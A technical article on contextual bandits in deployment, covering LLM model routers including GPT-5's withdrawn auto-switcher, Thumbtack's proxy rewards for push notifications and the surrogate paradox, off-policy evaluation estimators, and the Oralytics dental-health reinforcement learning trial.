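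If the router continues learning after this start, it keeps the bonus. If the operator freezes it, the router drops the bonus and always picks the model with the highest estimated reward. Freezing protects customers from experiments, but a frozen router cannot detect that a model has become worse, or that one it has stopped using has improved. Neither mode randomises, so the logs lack the propensities that Microsoft's engineers used to evaluate other policies. Bao and colleagues tested a variant that mixes LinUCB with epsilon-greedy, which would supply these propensities.

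### What the benchmark results show

*RouterArena* (2025) is a public platform for comparing routers. In its first assessment, of 12 routers, the commercial ones tended to be more accurate but cost far more, and routers in general did not always use cheaper models when they could have. OrcaRouter's developers tested their router on the platform's 8,400 queries with a pool of ten models. The platform's score combines accuracy with the logarithm of cost and gives accuracy much more weight.

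| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat, the best single model by this score | 70.31 |
| LinUCB without the offline start | 69.81 |
| Thompson sampling without the offline start | 70.00 |
| LinUCB with epsilon-greedy, without the offline start | 70.71 |
| LinUCB after a forced trial of every model, without the offline start | 70.74 |
| OrcaRouter as submitted | 72.08 |
| Regression on complete scores for the test queries | 73.54 |
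| The best-scoring model for every query | 80.72 |

OrcaRouter ranked second on the public leaderboard on 20 May 2026. It answered 75.54% of the queries correctly at a cost of $1.00 per thousand, while DeepSeek-chat alone answered 70.27% correctly at $0.10. The router costs ten times as much and answers about 53 more queries correctly per thousand, which works out to 1.7 cents for each additional correct answer. Many businesses would accept that price, but the router closes only about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for every query.

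The four algorithms without the offline start did little or no better than always calling DeepSeek-chat. They learned from 5,000 prompts, and each prompt provided a reward for only one of the ten models. LinUCB therefore had to estimate 424 weights from about 500 observations per model, on average. At Yahoo, it had six numbers per reader and millions of visits. A router with this many features needs either the offline scores or a lot of traffic.

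The regression in the second-last row scores higher than OrcaRouter, but its developers fitted it to the same queries they tested it on. They present it as a diagnostic, and its score reflects the benefits of both complete feedback and having seen the test queries. For the submitted router, the developers kept training and test data separate by removing 1,135 training prompts that closely resembled test queries, and they froze the router before the evaluation.

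Paraphrasing a request changed OrcaRouter's choice of model in 16.7% of cases, because the top two estimates were often nearly equal. Settling near-ties in favor of the model that did better on average in training reduced this to 2.4%. The rule also lowered performance by about 0.86 points, roughly half of OrcaRouter's lead over DeepSeek-chat alone.

All of these figures come from benchmarks rather than live traffic. The experiments generally set delay and penalties to zero, so they do not test how the router trades quality against waiting time.

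There is little evidence from live deployments. *CascadeRec* (2026) describes a content recommendation system that sends only some requests to an expensive model. In an A/B test lasting more than a month, the system cut the cost of running the models by about 10%, with no sign so far of worse results. That saving includes the effects of other changes that shipped with the new system. In offline tests, where the team could isolate the routing, escalating 60% of requests used 40–50% fewer tokens on the expensive model than escalating all of them. The two percentages measure different things, and a budget based on the offline figure would have overestimated the live saving.

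### Who supplies the reward

On a benchmark, an answer key or a grading model supplies the quality score. In a deployed product, who supplies it depends on the router. OrcaRouter leaves this to the operator, who can use an automatic check, a language model as judge, or user feedback.

BaRP, a router built by Wei, Yang and colleagues, is designed to receive a score for the chosen model's answer and the price of that answer after each request. It gets no scores for the other models, even in training. Its context includes a weight for quality and a weight for cost, which the team drew at random for each training example. An operator can therefore change the trade-off for any request without retraining. Raising the weight on cost from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the average cost by about four-fifths, with some loss of quality.

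BaRP averaged 70.8% across eight tasks at about a seventh of the cost of the largest model, which averaged 68.5%. It also beat two routers that had trained on complete scores for every model. This was probably because the routers differed in design, not because BaRP had less feedback, since a learner with complete scores can always ignore some of them.

Wei and colleagues also compared their training method, a policy gradient, with standard bandit algorithms on the same inputs. The policy gradient scored 0.74, epsilon-greedy 0.66, Thompson sampling 0.64 and LinUCB 0.62. They attribute the gap to the bandit algorithms' linear reward models, but when they replaced the last part of BaRP's network with a linear layer and trained it by policy gradient, it still scored 0.74. Something else about the training must therefore account for most of the difference.

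The scores in these experiments came from existing benchmark logs, with the other models' results hidden. People are seldom so obliging. Many will not rate an answer, and those who would may have no idea whether it deserves a 0.6 or a 0.8. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, ask for less: the router calls two models, and the user says which answer is better. Under their model of choice, if the two answers have utilities u₁ and u₂, the user prefers answer 1 with probability

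1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

so equal answers split the votes evenly, and an advantage of 1 wins 73% of them. The regret in each round is the utility of the best model minus the average for the two that the router called. A form of Thompson sampling uses the votes to learn which models suit which requests.

This feedback is easier to give, but the company pays for two answers every time it asks a user to compare them. In the contract example, comparing the mid-priced model with the reasoning model would cost 3 cents, more than using the reasoning model alone. The votes also don't reflect price, because the user sees only the answers, so the company has to add cost from its own records.

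A preference-based router may need offline data as well. When Chiang and colleagues described each model to the algorithm with an off-the-shelf text encoder, regret rose almost linearly, which means the router was learning very little. The regret curve flattened after they tuned an encoder on a small set of example questions and described each model by the kinds of question it handles well. They took those descriptions from existing scores for one benchmark and from labels showing which model had given the best answer for the other. The team simulated the users' votes in both experiments, using benchmark scores in one and ChatGPT's comparisons of answers in the other.

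*LLMRouter* (2026) collected votes from people who compared two answers shown in random positions in Slack. The best router's choices matched their preferences 77% of the time. Always choosing the largest model matched them 42% of the time, and always choosing the smallest matched them 55% of the time. The test covered just eight sessions, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but they are a reason not to assume that people will prefer the most capable model.

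If users give no feedback, the company can pay to have some answers graded by people or by a strong language model. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) assumes a budget for grading m answers out of T. Its algorithm selects the past requests whose grades are expected to be most informative. With K models and d numbers in the context, regret is at most of order dT√(K/m), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes four times as many grades.

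*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* trains a predictor on old data to estimate how well models that the router did not call would have done, and uses these estimates in place of some of the missing rewards. If there are ten models and the router gets predictions for four uncalled ones in each round, it needs in theory about as much exploration as it would with two models. But if the predictions are bad, their errors can outweigh the benefit of exploring less. A more cautious version also keeps an estimate based only on real rewards and shifts weight towards whichever estimate does better.

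In a chat, the user's next message is also feedback on the previous answer. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts each message into four groups: satisfied, needs clarification, wrong answer, or wants a different approach. After a complaint, the router can send the rest of the conversation to a stronger model. This requires no extra effort from the user, but it fits the bandit model poorly. The stronger model inherits an annoyed user and a conversation that has already gone wrong, so its rewards partly reflect the earlier choice of model.

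### GPT-5's router

OpenAI began routing messages from hundreds of millions of people when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. For each message, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Until then, ChatGPT users had picked models from a menu or stayed with the default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5 as a single system that switched automatically. OpenAI said at the launch that it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness.

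OpenAI has not said that the router was a contextual bandit. It can be read as one, with the conversation as the context, the two models as the actions, and the three signals combined as the reward. The company might equally have trained an ordinary classifier on the same data. Either way, users would have reacted only to the model that the router chose.

After GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the automatic switcher had at times made the model perform much worse (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps*, The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI promised to improve the switching and to make clear which model was answering. Routing was only part of the trouble, although one headline read *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Many users also disliked GPT-5's colder manner, and OpenAI brought back an older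 model, GPT-4o (Roytburg, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, 2025).

The training signals may have mixed up the two complaints. OpenAI listed model switches as one of these signals, and someone who left GPT-5 for GPT-4o over tone had switched models. If OpenAI counted such switches, they gave the router no information about whether the question had needed more reasoning. The signal also came mostly from a minority, because only paying users could pick models by hand, and they may be more patient than people on the free plan.

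The router got more people to use reasoning models. Altman said in August 2025 that the share of users who used one each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeated these figures four months later, when OpenAI was removing the router for most of its users.

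OpenAI said in a note dated 11 December 2025 that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). From then on, they got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they asked for reasoning. WIRED, which first reported the change, said the router had become a burden because reasoning models cost much more to run and can take minutes to answer, and because, according to one unnamed source, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day.

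Both reasons support the same decision, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. The claim about daily use comes from a single source, and OpenAI has published no experiment that tests it.

### What the reward should have been

If the source is right, the router was giving people better answers, but some users were leaving. None of the three signals OpenAI named directly measures waiting time, so delay would have affected those signals only if it made people switch models or changed which answer they preferred.

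The obvious fix is to penalize delay, as OrcaRouter's formula does. In the contract example, the reasoning model takes 18 seconds longer than the mid-priced one, but its expected quality is 0.15 higher. Even if cost has no weight, the formula favors the mid-priced model once the weight on delay exceeds 0.5. A lawyer checking a contract would readily wait 18 seconds, but someone settling an argument over dinner might not, so a single weight will be wrong for many people. BaRP's adjustable weights would let the company set a different weight for each user or request, if it can find out what each person wants.

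Daily use would have been a poor reward for training OpenAI's router to make individual choices. A person may send twenty messages in a day, and whether they return the next day is weak evidence of which ones the router mishandled. Daily use also depends on factors unrelated to the quality of the answers, such as habit and reminders.

A penalty on delay does not fully solve the problem, because a bandit maximises the reward per request and ignores how its choices affect which requests arrive later. If slow answers drive impatient people away, the remaining requests come from patient people who rate slow answers highly. The average reward can then rise while the number of users falls, and a router that keeps training on this traffic would learn to give delay little weight. MSN saw no such conflict between clicks and return visits, but ChatGPT's router may have faced one between the reward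 per answer and the number of users.

Users' behaviour is also an imperfect guide in the other direction. Someone who gets a quick, confident but wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong, and will come back the next day. Ratings and daily use miss such errors, and measured correctness catches them only on questions with a known answer. A company that relied only on users' reactions would therefore give them too little reasoning on the questions they cannot check themselves. The Decoder's article makes the related complaint that people have learned to expect faster to be better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise instead of withdrawing the router.

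It is probably most workable to score each answer on correctness, preference and delay, and to set the weight on delay using a long A/B test that counts how many people return. The router can then learn quickly from the per-answer reward, while the test shows whether that reward is the right one. OpenAI has adjusted reasoning time in a somewhat similar way. In January 2026 it shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses, and it made another small cut in February. OpenAI attributes these changes to continuing experiments on the balance between quality and speed.

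### Routing in ChatGPT since the withdrawal

Automatic switching lasted four months on the free plan but thirteen on the Plus and Pro plans. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the main menu to a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI retired it for Plus and Pro users worldwide on 14 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

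Users of these plans now choose how much reasoning they want, from Instant up to Extra High and Pro. OpenAI's help pages explain that typing "think harder" no longer changes the level. Free and Go users have a Think button for harder questions. Companies and universities that manage their own ChatGPT accounts have separate rules on automatic switching.

On Plus and Pro, ChatGPT can still switch models automatically, but only for safety. OpenAI began doing this in 2025, when it sent parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. That October it started sending them to an updated version of the fast model, which by then handled them just as well and replied sooner. Routing for safety has a much clearer aim than guessing who would like a longer answer, and it does not depend on whether the user minds waiting.

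By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was producing both instant and more deeply reasoned answers for Plus and Pro users, so the decision was how long one model should think. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT's chat tab in October, can begin answering while it is still thinking and add further findings later. This reduces the tradeoff between speed and quality, although OpenAI still pays for the extra reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-6's successor, GPT-6.2, as rolling out for both Instant and Thinking.

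## Push notifications at Thumbtack and rewards that arrive late

A router can record the price of an answer within seconds, but a company that sends marketing messages may wait a month to learn whether one worked. Thumbtack, an online marketplace for plumbers, cleaners and other local professionals, faces this problem with push notifications. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit built at the company that picks one of about five messages for each user.

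Thumbtack wants conversions, such as bookings or purchases, and counts them over 30 days. A bandit that learned from conversions would send messages for a month before getting its first complete result. The team therefore trained it on a proxy reward, a same-day signal that stands in for conversions. They don't disclose what the signal measured, to protect company data.

Lee and colleagues proposed five checks to run before a company trusts such a bandit, and tried them on the log of a test in which users received random messages for several weeks.

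- Alignment: do the messages with a higher proxy reward also bring more conversions?
- Tool fit: does a contextual bandit beat a single fixed message, or a bandit that ignores the user?
- Learnability: can the bandit find the best policy for this reward, and how fast?
- Off-policy hygiene: are the estimates from logged data precise enough, with correct margins of error?
- Delay budget: how long will it take to get a result worth trusting?

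The individual tests are mostly older, and a candidate that passes all five has only earned a live trial.

### A proxy that ranks the messages backwards

A proxy can track the later reward across users and still rank the messages wrongly. In the invented example below, a marketplace sends each of three messages to 1,000 randomly chosen users, and the proxy is whether they open the app that day.

| Message | Opened the app | Conversions among those who opened it | Conversions among the rest | All conversions |
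|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your discount ends tonight" | 400 | 32 (8%) | 6 (1%) | 38 |
| "Finish your request" | 250 | 35 (14%) | 15 (2%) | 50 |
| "Three plumbers near you are free" | 100 | 25 (25%) | 45 (5%) | 70 |

The discount message gets the most opens but the fewest conversions. A bandit rewarded for opens would learn to send it to everyone and get 38 conversions per thousand users, while random messages would get about 53. An analyst who checked only whether users who open the app convert more often would approve the proxy, because 12% of the 750 users who opened it converted, compared with 3% of the others. This is the surrogate paradox, in which the proxy rises with the outcome across users, but choosing actions to raise the proxy makes the outcome worse.

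The correlation across users mostly reflects who they are. Someone with a leaking pipe is likely to open the app and to book, regardless of the message. The bandit controls only the message, and the discount message attracts many people who are merely curious.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes the surrogate index, a prediction of a long-term outcome from short-term measurements. The index can stand in for the outcome if, among users with the same index, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received. Opening the app fails this condition in the example, because 8% of users who opened it after one message converted, compared with 25% after another.

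Lee and colleagues average the proxy reward and the conversions for each message, then compare how the two averages rank the messages. A rank correlation of +1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Thumbtack's same-day reward correlated with conversion across users, but across messages the correlation was about −0.8, so the bandit was learning to favour messages that converted poorly. Measuring the signal over a longer period made the correlation positive.

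The team warns that five messages are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the two rankings were unrelated, five messages would produce a correlation of −0.8 or lower about one time in fifteen. Only the differences in conversion between the messages were statistically significant. The team still treats the result as a reason to drop the reward. That seems right, because a replacement was available and the check took almost no effort.

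To test the check on a case where they knew the answer, they simulated messages with true conversion rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30% and gave the worst message the largest boost in the proxy. Across users, the proxy had a correlation of +0.77 with conversion, but a policy that maximised it settled on the worst message and got half as many conversions as random choice. The size of that loss follows from the rates they chose, so it doesn't show how much a real company would lose. The more useful result is that a matching simulation with a harmless proxy gave a correlation of +0.80 across users, so a user-level check could hardly have distinguished the two proxies.

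*Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments* describes a bandit that placed advertisements for a bank. The live bandit acquired 8% more customers than a control policy. In simulations, optimising for clicks instead of conversions reduced new customers by about 10%.

Lee and colleagues also produced the paradox on public data without deliberately adding a bias. They used a dataset of seven forest types, where each action is a guess at the type, the true outcome is whether the guess is correct, and the proxy is a classifier's confidence in the guess. Engineers often give rare classes extra weight in training so that a classifier does not perform poorly on them. As the team increased that weight, the policy based on the classifier's confidence went from 50% better than always guessing the most common type to 83% worse.

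However, the check detected the problem late. At the middle setting, the policy was already 27% worse than the fixed guess, but the correlation across forest types was still +0.21 and turned negative only at the next setting. A company that stops only when the correlation is negative will catch severe reversals but may miss milder ones that already do damage.

It is hard to know how often this happens in practice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that a change rarely helps in the short run but harms in the long run, or the reverse. The paper cites an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

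Much of this evidence follows the same measure over time, such as the number of daily users. Thumbtack used one measure in place of another, which is riskier. The experts also said that short-run versions of an outcome can work poorly for infrequent, one-time events such as travel bookings, and hiring a plumber is probably another such event. In one of their examples of a reversal, Facebook filtered out irrelevant notifications, and people initially spent less time on the site but after a year spent more than the control group. A bandit like Thumbtack's, which only chooses which message to send, could not have detected this effect.

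### Estimates that use a model of the reward

Even with a better reward, an engineer still has to evaluate new policies on the old log. This is called off-policy evaluation. With five equally likely messages, inverse propensity scoring uses the rewards from only about a fifth of the records and counts each five times.

The direct method uses every record. The engineer fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of message a for a user with context x, then averages the predictions for the messages that the new policy π would send:

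direct(π) = (1/N) Σ q̂(xₜ, π(xₜ))

If the model is wrong, the estimate is usually wrong too. Doubly robust estimation starts with the same predictions and corrects them wherever the log contains the message that the new policy would have sent:

DR(π) = (1/N) Σ [ q̂(xₜ, π(xₜ)) + 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} · (rₜ − q̂(xₜ, aₜ)) / pₜ ]

Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that a user will open the app after a certain message, the true chance is 70%, and the log contains that message with probability 0.2. The direct method counts this user as 0.6. Doubly robust estimation also starts from 0.6, but when the log contains the message, it adds the model's error, rₜ − q̂, divided by 0.2. The expected contribution is 0.6 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.6)/0.2 = 0.7, which is correct. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is also correct on average if the model is right and the propensities are wrong, since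 the errors then average zero.

In this example, the variance is a little over a third of what inverse propensity scoring would give. The advantage nearly disappears when rewards are rare. If 5% of users convert, even a perfect model reduces the variance by only about 4%, because almost all the variance comes from the few conversions.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on public logs of recommendations from a pool of about 80 items at ZOZOTOWN, a large online fashion shop. They evaluated a Thompson sampling policy whose true click rate was 0.420%. The direct method's 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, did not contain that rate. The intervals from inverse propensity scoring and doubly robust estimation both did, but they were about 20 times as wide.

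An engineer who chose the method with the narrowest interval would have picked the wrong one. The direct method's interval is narrow because it measures only how much the predictions vary between samples and doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong in all of them.

The ZOZOTOWN example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample had about 10,000 impressions and, at a click rate of 0.42%, only about 42 clicks. If the "true" rate comes from a sample of this size, its margin of error is about 0.13 percentage points, roughly seven times its distance from the direct method's interval. The forest data provide firmer evidence because the dataset contains every correct answer. The direct method's interval on that data ran from 67.9% to 68.8%, while the true value was 72.9%. In simulations, the direct method's error did not shrink as the sample grew from 500 to 50,000 events.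 A richer model could reduce the error, but an engineer could not tell from the width of the interval that one was necessary.

Even with a sound estimator, the confidence interval can also be wrong. The bootstrap recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the log, and the spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. A margin of error for the average of those results is too narrow, because it shrinks as resamples are added even though the log is no bigger. Lee and colleagues warn that a careless bootstrap can make every candidate look like a significant improvement. With correct intervals, none of the candidate rewards at Thumbtack led to a policy that clearly beat the one already in use.

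### Rewards that tie in a batch estimate

A company might compare two rewards by training a policy on each, using the whole log, and estimating how many conversions each policy would bring. If the estimates are about the same, that shows only that the rewards work about equally well with that much data. A live bandit starts with far less data and has to send messages while it learns.

Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards with the same best policy. The bandit received one reward after every message and the other after only 10% of messages. Policies trained on the complete log were equally good for either reward. The team then replayed the log event by event, as the Yahoo team had done. Early in the replay, the bandit with the frequent reward was ahead by 50 percentage points.

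The difference also appeared on a public simulator built by other researchers. After 18,000 rounds, the bandit trained on the frequent reward had closed about three-quarters of the gap between random choice and the best possible policy, while the one trained on the infrequent reward had closed about two-fifths. At Thumbtack, the bandit also seemed to learn faster from the more frequent reward, but the intervals overlapped. A replay with five messages discards four in five records, so Lee and colleagues trust only the order and rough shape of the learning curves.

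In these simulations, a missing reward gives the bandit no information. When a user ignores a notification, the recorded zero does give it some, so the tenfold gap may not carry over to a reward that is merely rare. It is still sensible to choose, from the rewards that pass the alignment check, the one that provides a usable signal most often. Alignment has to come first because a frequent signal that ranks the messages backwards leads the bandit to the wrong message sooner.

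### Personalisation or a safer bet

In Thumbtack's offline analysis, only the contextual policy beat random messages. Lee and colleagues think it may have done so because it avoided relying entirely on a bad message, not because different users need different messages.

A simulation used five messages with conversion rates evenly spaced from 17% to 23%. The rates were the same for every user, so personalisation could not help. A contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, entirely because it sent the better messages more often. Sending everyone the best message would have beaten random choice by 15%, but a company has to guess which message is best. In 31% of 100 simulated datasets, the message that did best in the training period was not the best one afterwards.

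A company that commits to the wrong message can therefore do worse than a contextual policy that spreads its choices. If it then uses that message as the baseline, it will wrongly attribute the difference to personalisation. A fairer baseline is the message that turns out to be best. Lee and colleagues use a doubly robust method to estimate how much an ideal choice for each user would gain over that message. In simulations, they found no gain when users did not differ and gains of 72% to 143% when users did. At Thumbtack, the estimated gain was close to zero.

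The direct method did badly at this task, estimating a gain of up to 32% with 20 messages when there was nothing to personalise. Choosing the highest of 20 noisy predictions for each user tends to select overestimates, and the method does not use logged rewards to correct them.

A company can also give up on personalisation too early. In another simulation, the users fell into five equal groups, each with a different best message. That message converted 40% of the group, and any other message converted 15%. Every message therefore averaged 20% across all users, and a test comparing the messages showed no significant difference (p = 0.75). A policy that matched messages to groups would have doubled conversions.

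### How long the company has to wait

MSN held each record for ten minutes before learning from it. For marketing messages, the delay is a matter of days, and it enters the timetable twice:

time to a trustworthy result ≈ reward delay + time to collect enough data + time for conversions to mature

A 7-day reward measurement, two weeks of sending and a 30-day conversion period add up to 51 days. Doubling the number of users might shorten the sending by a week, but the other 37 days would remain. In simulations with a 14-day reward delay, the bandit had not settled on a good policy by day 60.

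At Thumbtack, a longer measurement period corrected the direction of the reward, but each extra day delays the bandit's first feedback by a day. Other researchers model the delay so that a bandit can learn from partial results. Lee and colleagues kept to a fast proxy and recommend checking periodically that it still aligns with conversion, since the relation between the two can change.

### When the options hardly differ

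The team later ran a new test with five messages and LinUCB, using the reward its checks had selected. A random 10% of choices still provided clean data for comparing rewards. According to these data, a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom on conversions after 25 days. Adding an app-session signal to the reward roughly tripled the share of users who gave the bandit a non-zero reward, but did not change which messages it chose.

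In the one segment of users where the messages clearly differed in performance, the trained policy did 43% better than random assignment. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in 500 comparisons (z = 3.11), but Lee and colleagues label it an exploratory subgroup finding. If they identified the segment from the same results, the 43% is probably too high. The policy produced no measurable gain for the business as a whole. Most conversions came from a different segment, where the differences in performance among the five messages were within noise.

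The near-tie also weakens the evidence about the reward. When messages convert almost equally well, their ranking is mostly noise, and a bandit that gets the order wrong loses little. To measure how much the choice of reward matters, the team would need to randomly assign users to a bandit trained on the old reward or one trained on the new reward, which they name as the next experiment.

Amazon Payments had a similar result in 2026, when it used LinUCB to choose what customers saw on the way to signing up for a product, based on their payment habits and mix of transactions. In a seven-week A/B test, the completion rate rose by a high single-digit percentage in relative terms for one group of customers but did not improve for another. Le Fil IA's *Améliorer la conversion à chaque étape du tunnel d'acquisition* (2026), an AI-written summary of Amazon's post on the AWS Machine Learning Blog,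 reports that the team blamed the content, not the model, for the lack of improvement.

That explanation is plausible and matches Thumbtack's experience. But a bandit would also fail if different content suited different customers and the context lacked the information to tell those customers apart. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires a random slice of traffic, like Thumbtack's, and an analysis by type of customer. Amazon's team chose LinUCB partly because its deterministic rule makes each decision reproducible and easy to audit, but the logs from such a rule can't be used to distinguish between the explanations unless some randomness is added.

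In an earlier Amazon experiment, the options differed much more in performance. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) used a bandit to choose between combinations of content on a web page. The winning layout did 44% better than the worst and 21% better than the median, according to the blog post *An efficient bandit algorithm for real-time multivariate optimization* (2017). The experiment used no information about the customer, but with differences this large, finding one good layout for everyone was already valuable.

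Amazon's team expects bandits to become more important because generative AI has made it easy to write dozens of variants of a message. But when the variants are paraphrases of the same offer, a bandit gains little by choosing among them, and it has to test each one on live traffic to find that out.

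## The Oralytics trial and the cost of exploring on patients

When Thumbtack's bandit picks a poor message, the company may lose a booking. Oralytics, a smartphone app for people at risk of dental disease, used a similar algorithm to decide when to send patients prompts about brushing their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles.

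Each participant got an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before the person's usual brushing time, the algorithm chose whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or a motivational message. That makes 140 decisions per person. The brushing score was the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180 so that the algorithm would not encourage overbrushing. Almost half of the scores were zero.

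### Why the designers chose a bandit

Oralytics used a form of Thompson sampling with a linear model of the reward. The context included whether it was morning or evening, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that time, and whether they had opened the app the day before.

A contextual bandit treats each choice as having no effect on later ones, which is wrong here because people get tired of prompts. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that a Markov decision process may describe the problem better, but they chose a bandit because their data were limited and noisy.

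In a pilot study, brushing scores varied around the model's predictions with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. By a rough calculation, if someone gets prompts at half of their 140 decisions, the estimated effect of a prompt on that person has a standard error of about 10 seconds, which is too large to detect a real effect of 5 seconds. The team therefore trained a single model on everyone's data. With 72 people (a software fault spoiled the data of the other seven), the standard error falls to about 1.2 seconds. But the model treats any two people in the same context alike, even if they respond differently.

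After the trial, the team fitted a simulator to the participants' data and used it to rerun the trial with and without pooling. The average score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worth it, but a gain of 0.3 seconds of brushing is negligible.

Noise also explains why a simpler model can make better decisions than a more realistic one. Suppose a prompt adds 4 seconds to the next brushing but takes a total of 2 seconds off later ones, because the person becomes less attentive to prompts. Sending it is the right choice, since the net gain is 2 seconds. A bandit ignores the later loss, which biases its estimate, but not by enough to change the decision. It estimates a benefit of 4 seconds with a standard error of 1.2 and almost always gets the sign right. A full reinforcement learning algorithm also has to estimate the later loss,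 which is harder because the loss is spread over many brushings. If that estimate has a standard error of 5 seconds, the algorithm gets the sign of the net effect wrong about 35% of the time.

If the later loss were 6 seconds, the bias would be large enough, and the bandit would almost always send prompts that do harm.

### A penalty for too many prompts

To guard against this, the designers subtracted a penalty from the brushing score whenever the algorithm sent a prompt. The penalty was 80 if the person's recent scores averaged more than 111 seconds and they had received prompts at more than half of recent decisions. Another 40 applied to anyone who had received prompts at more than 80% of recent decisions. Both measures covered the past week and gave the latest days more weight.

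The table shows the resulting rewards, assuming that a prompt adds 5 seconds and that the person otherwise brushes as well as they have recently.

| Recent brushing score | Recent share of prompts | Reward without a prompt | Reward with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60% | 60 | 65 |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 60 | 25 |
| 120 seconds | 40% | 120 | 125 |
| 120 seconds | 60% | 120 | 45 |
| 120 seconds | 85% | 120 | 5 |

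In a Markov decision process, sending a prompt in state s is the better choice if the immediate gain exceeds the loss of future value:

r(s, prompt) − r(s, no prompt) > E[V(s′) | no prompt] − E[V(s′) | prompt]

Here V(s′) is the total reward expected from the next state onward. An ordinary bandit sets the right-hand side to zero. Oralytics replaced it with the cost, a fixed guess, so the algorithm had nothing extra to learn. In the example with a later loss of 6 seconds, a correct guess would give a net estimate of −2 with the same small standard error, and the bandit would be wrong only about 5% of the time.

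The guess has weak support. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested different penalties in simulation, and a penalty of zero did worst in every setting. But their simulated people became less responsive to prompts under the same conditions that trigger the penalty. The result therefore shows that the penalty helps if the designers are right about what tires people, but not whether they are right.

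The team first planned to set both penalties at 100. The pilot data then suggested lower penalties, because people who had received more prompts brushed for longer. But the pilot had only nine usable participants, and its data also suggested that prompts made people brush worse, which the team considered nonsensical. The team compromised on 80 and 40. About three-quarters of the time in the trial, people had received prompts at 45% or less of recent decisions, so the penalties seldom applied.

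Susan Murphy's group at Harvard, which helped design Oralytics, has since tested full reinforcement learning for a trial called ADAPT, which will send physical activity suggestions to about 75 cardiac patients for 36 weeks. The reward is each patient's score on a weekly questionnaire about how they feel about exercise, so up to 12 decisions share one score. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs in a simulator built from the data of 28 people in an earlier trial. Standard full reinforcement learning did no better than sending suggestions at random. The only design that did better than random also had a learned rule for dividing each week's score among that week's decisions, and its advantage was small unless suggestions had strong effects.

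This supports the Oralytics team's doubts about learning delayed effects from so few people. But Liu and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.9 beat one of 0.5, so a shorter horizon is not always safer. Their comparison did not include a bandit with a cost term.

### Limits, backups and what broke

Oralytics kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8. When the estimated benefit was zero, the probability was about 0.3. Someone who got no benefit from prompts would therefore receive an average of at least 28 over the 140 decisions. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which describes an earlier exercise app with similar limits, explains that they let researchers analyse other policies from the data afterwards and keep the algorithm exploring instead of locking itself into one policy. With a minimum of 0.2, no record has a weight above five in inverse propensity scoring.

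Before the trial, the team tested candidate algorithms in 12 simulated environments, which differed in how strongly prompts affected brushing and how quickly people tired of them. The team had to invent these effects because the 31 people whose brushing data it used had never received prompts.

The trial's rules also made it hard to fix problems while it was running. Researchers register a clinical trial in advance so that others know exactly what it tested, and changing the algorithm halfway would undermine that. The team therefore wrote its backup procedures beforehand.

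The most useful of these was a schedule of future decisions stored on the participant's phone. The app could fetch new decisions only when the participant opened it, so every morning the server made decisions for all of that person's remaining days. It used current data for that day and partly outdated data for the next 13 days, then chose at random with 50-50 odds for each later decision. When the server went down in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 and 24 people, their phones kept using the last schedule. If the server could not build a schedule from the policy, it made every decision at random with the same odds. If a record was faulty, the server stored it but did not train on it.

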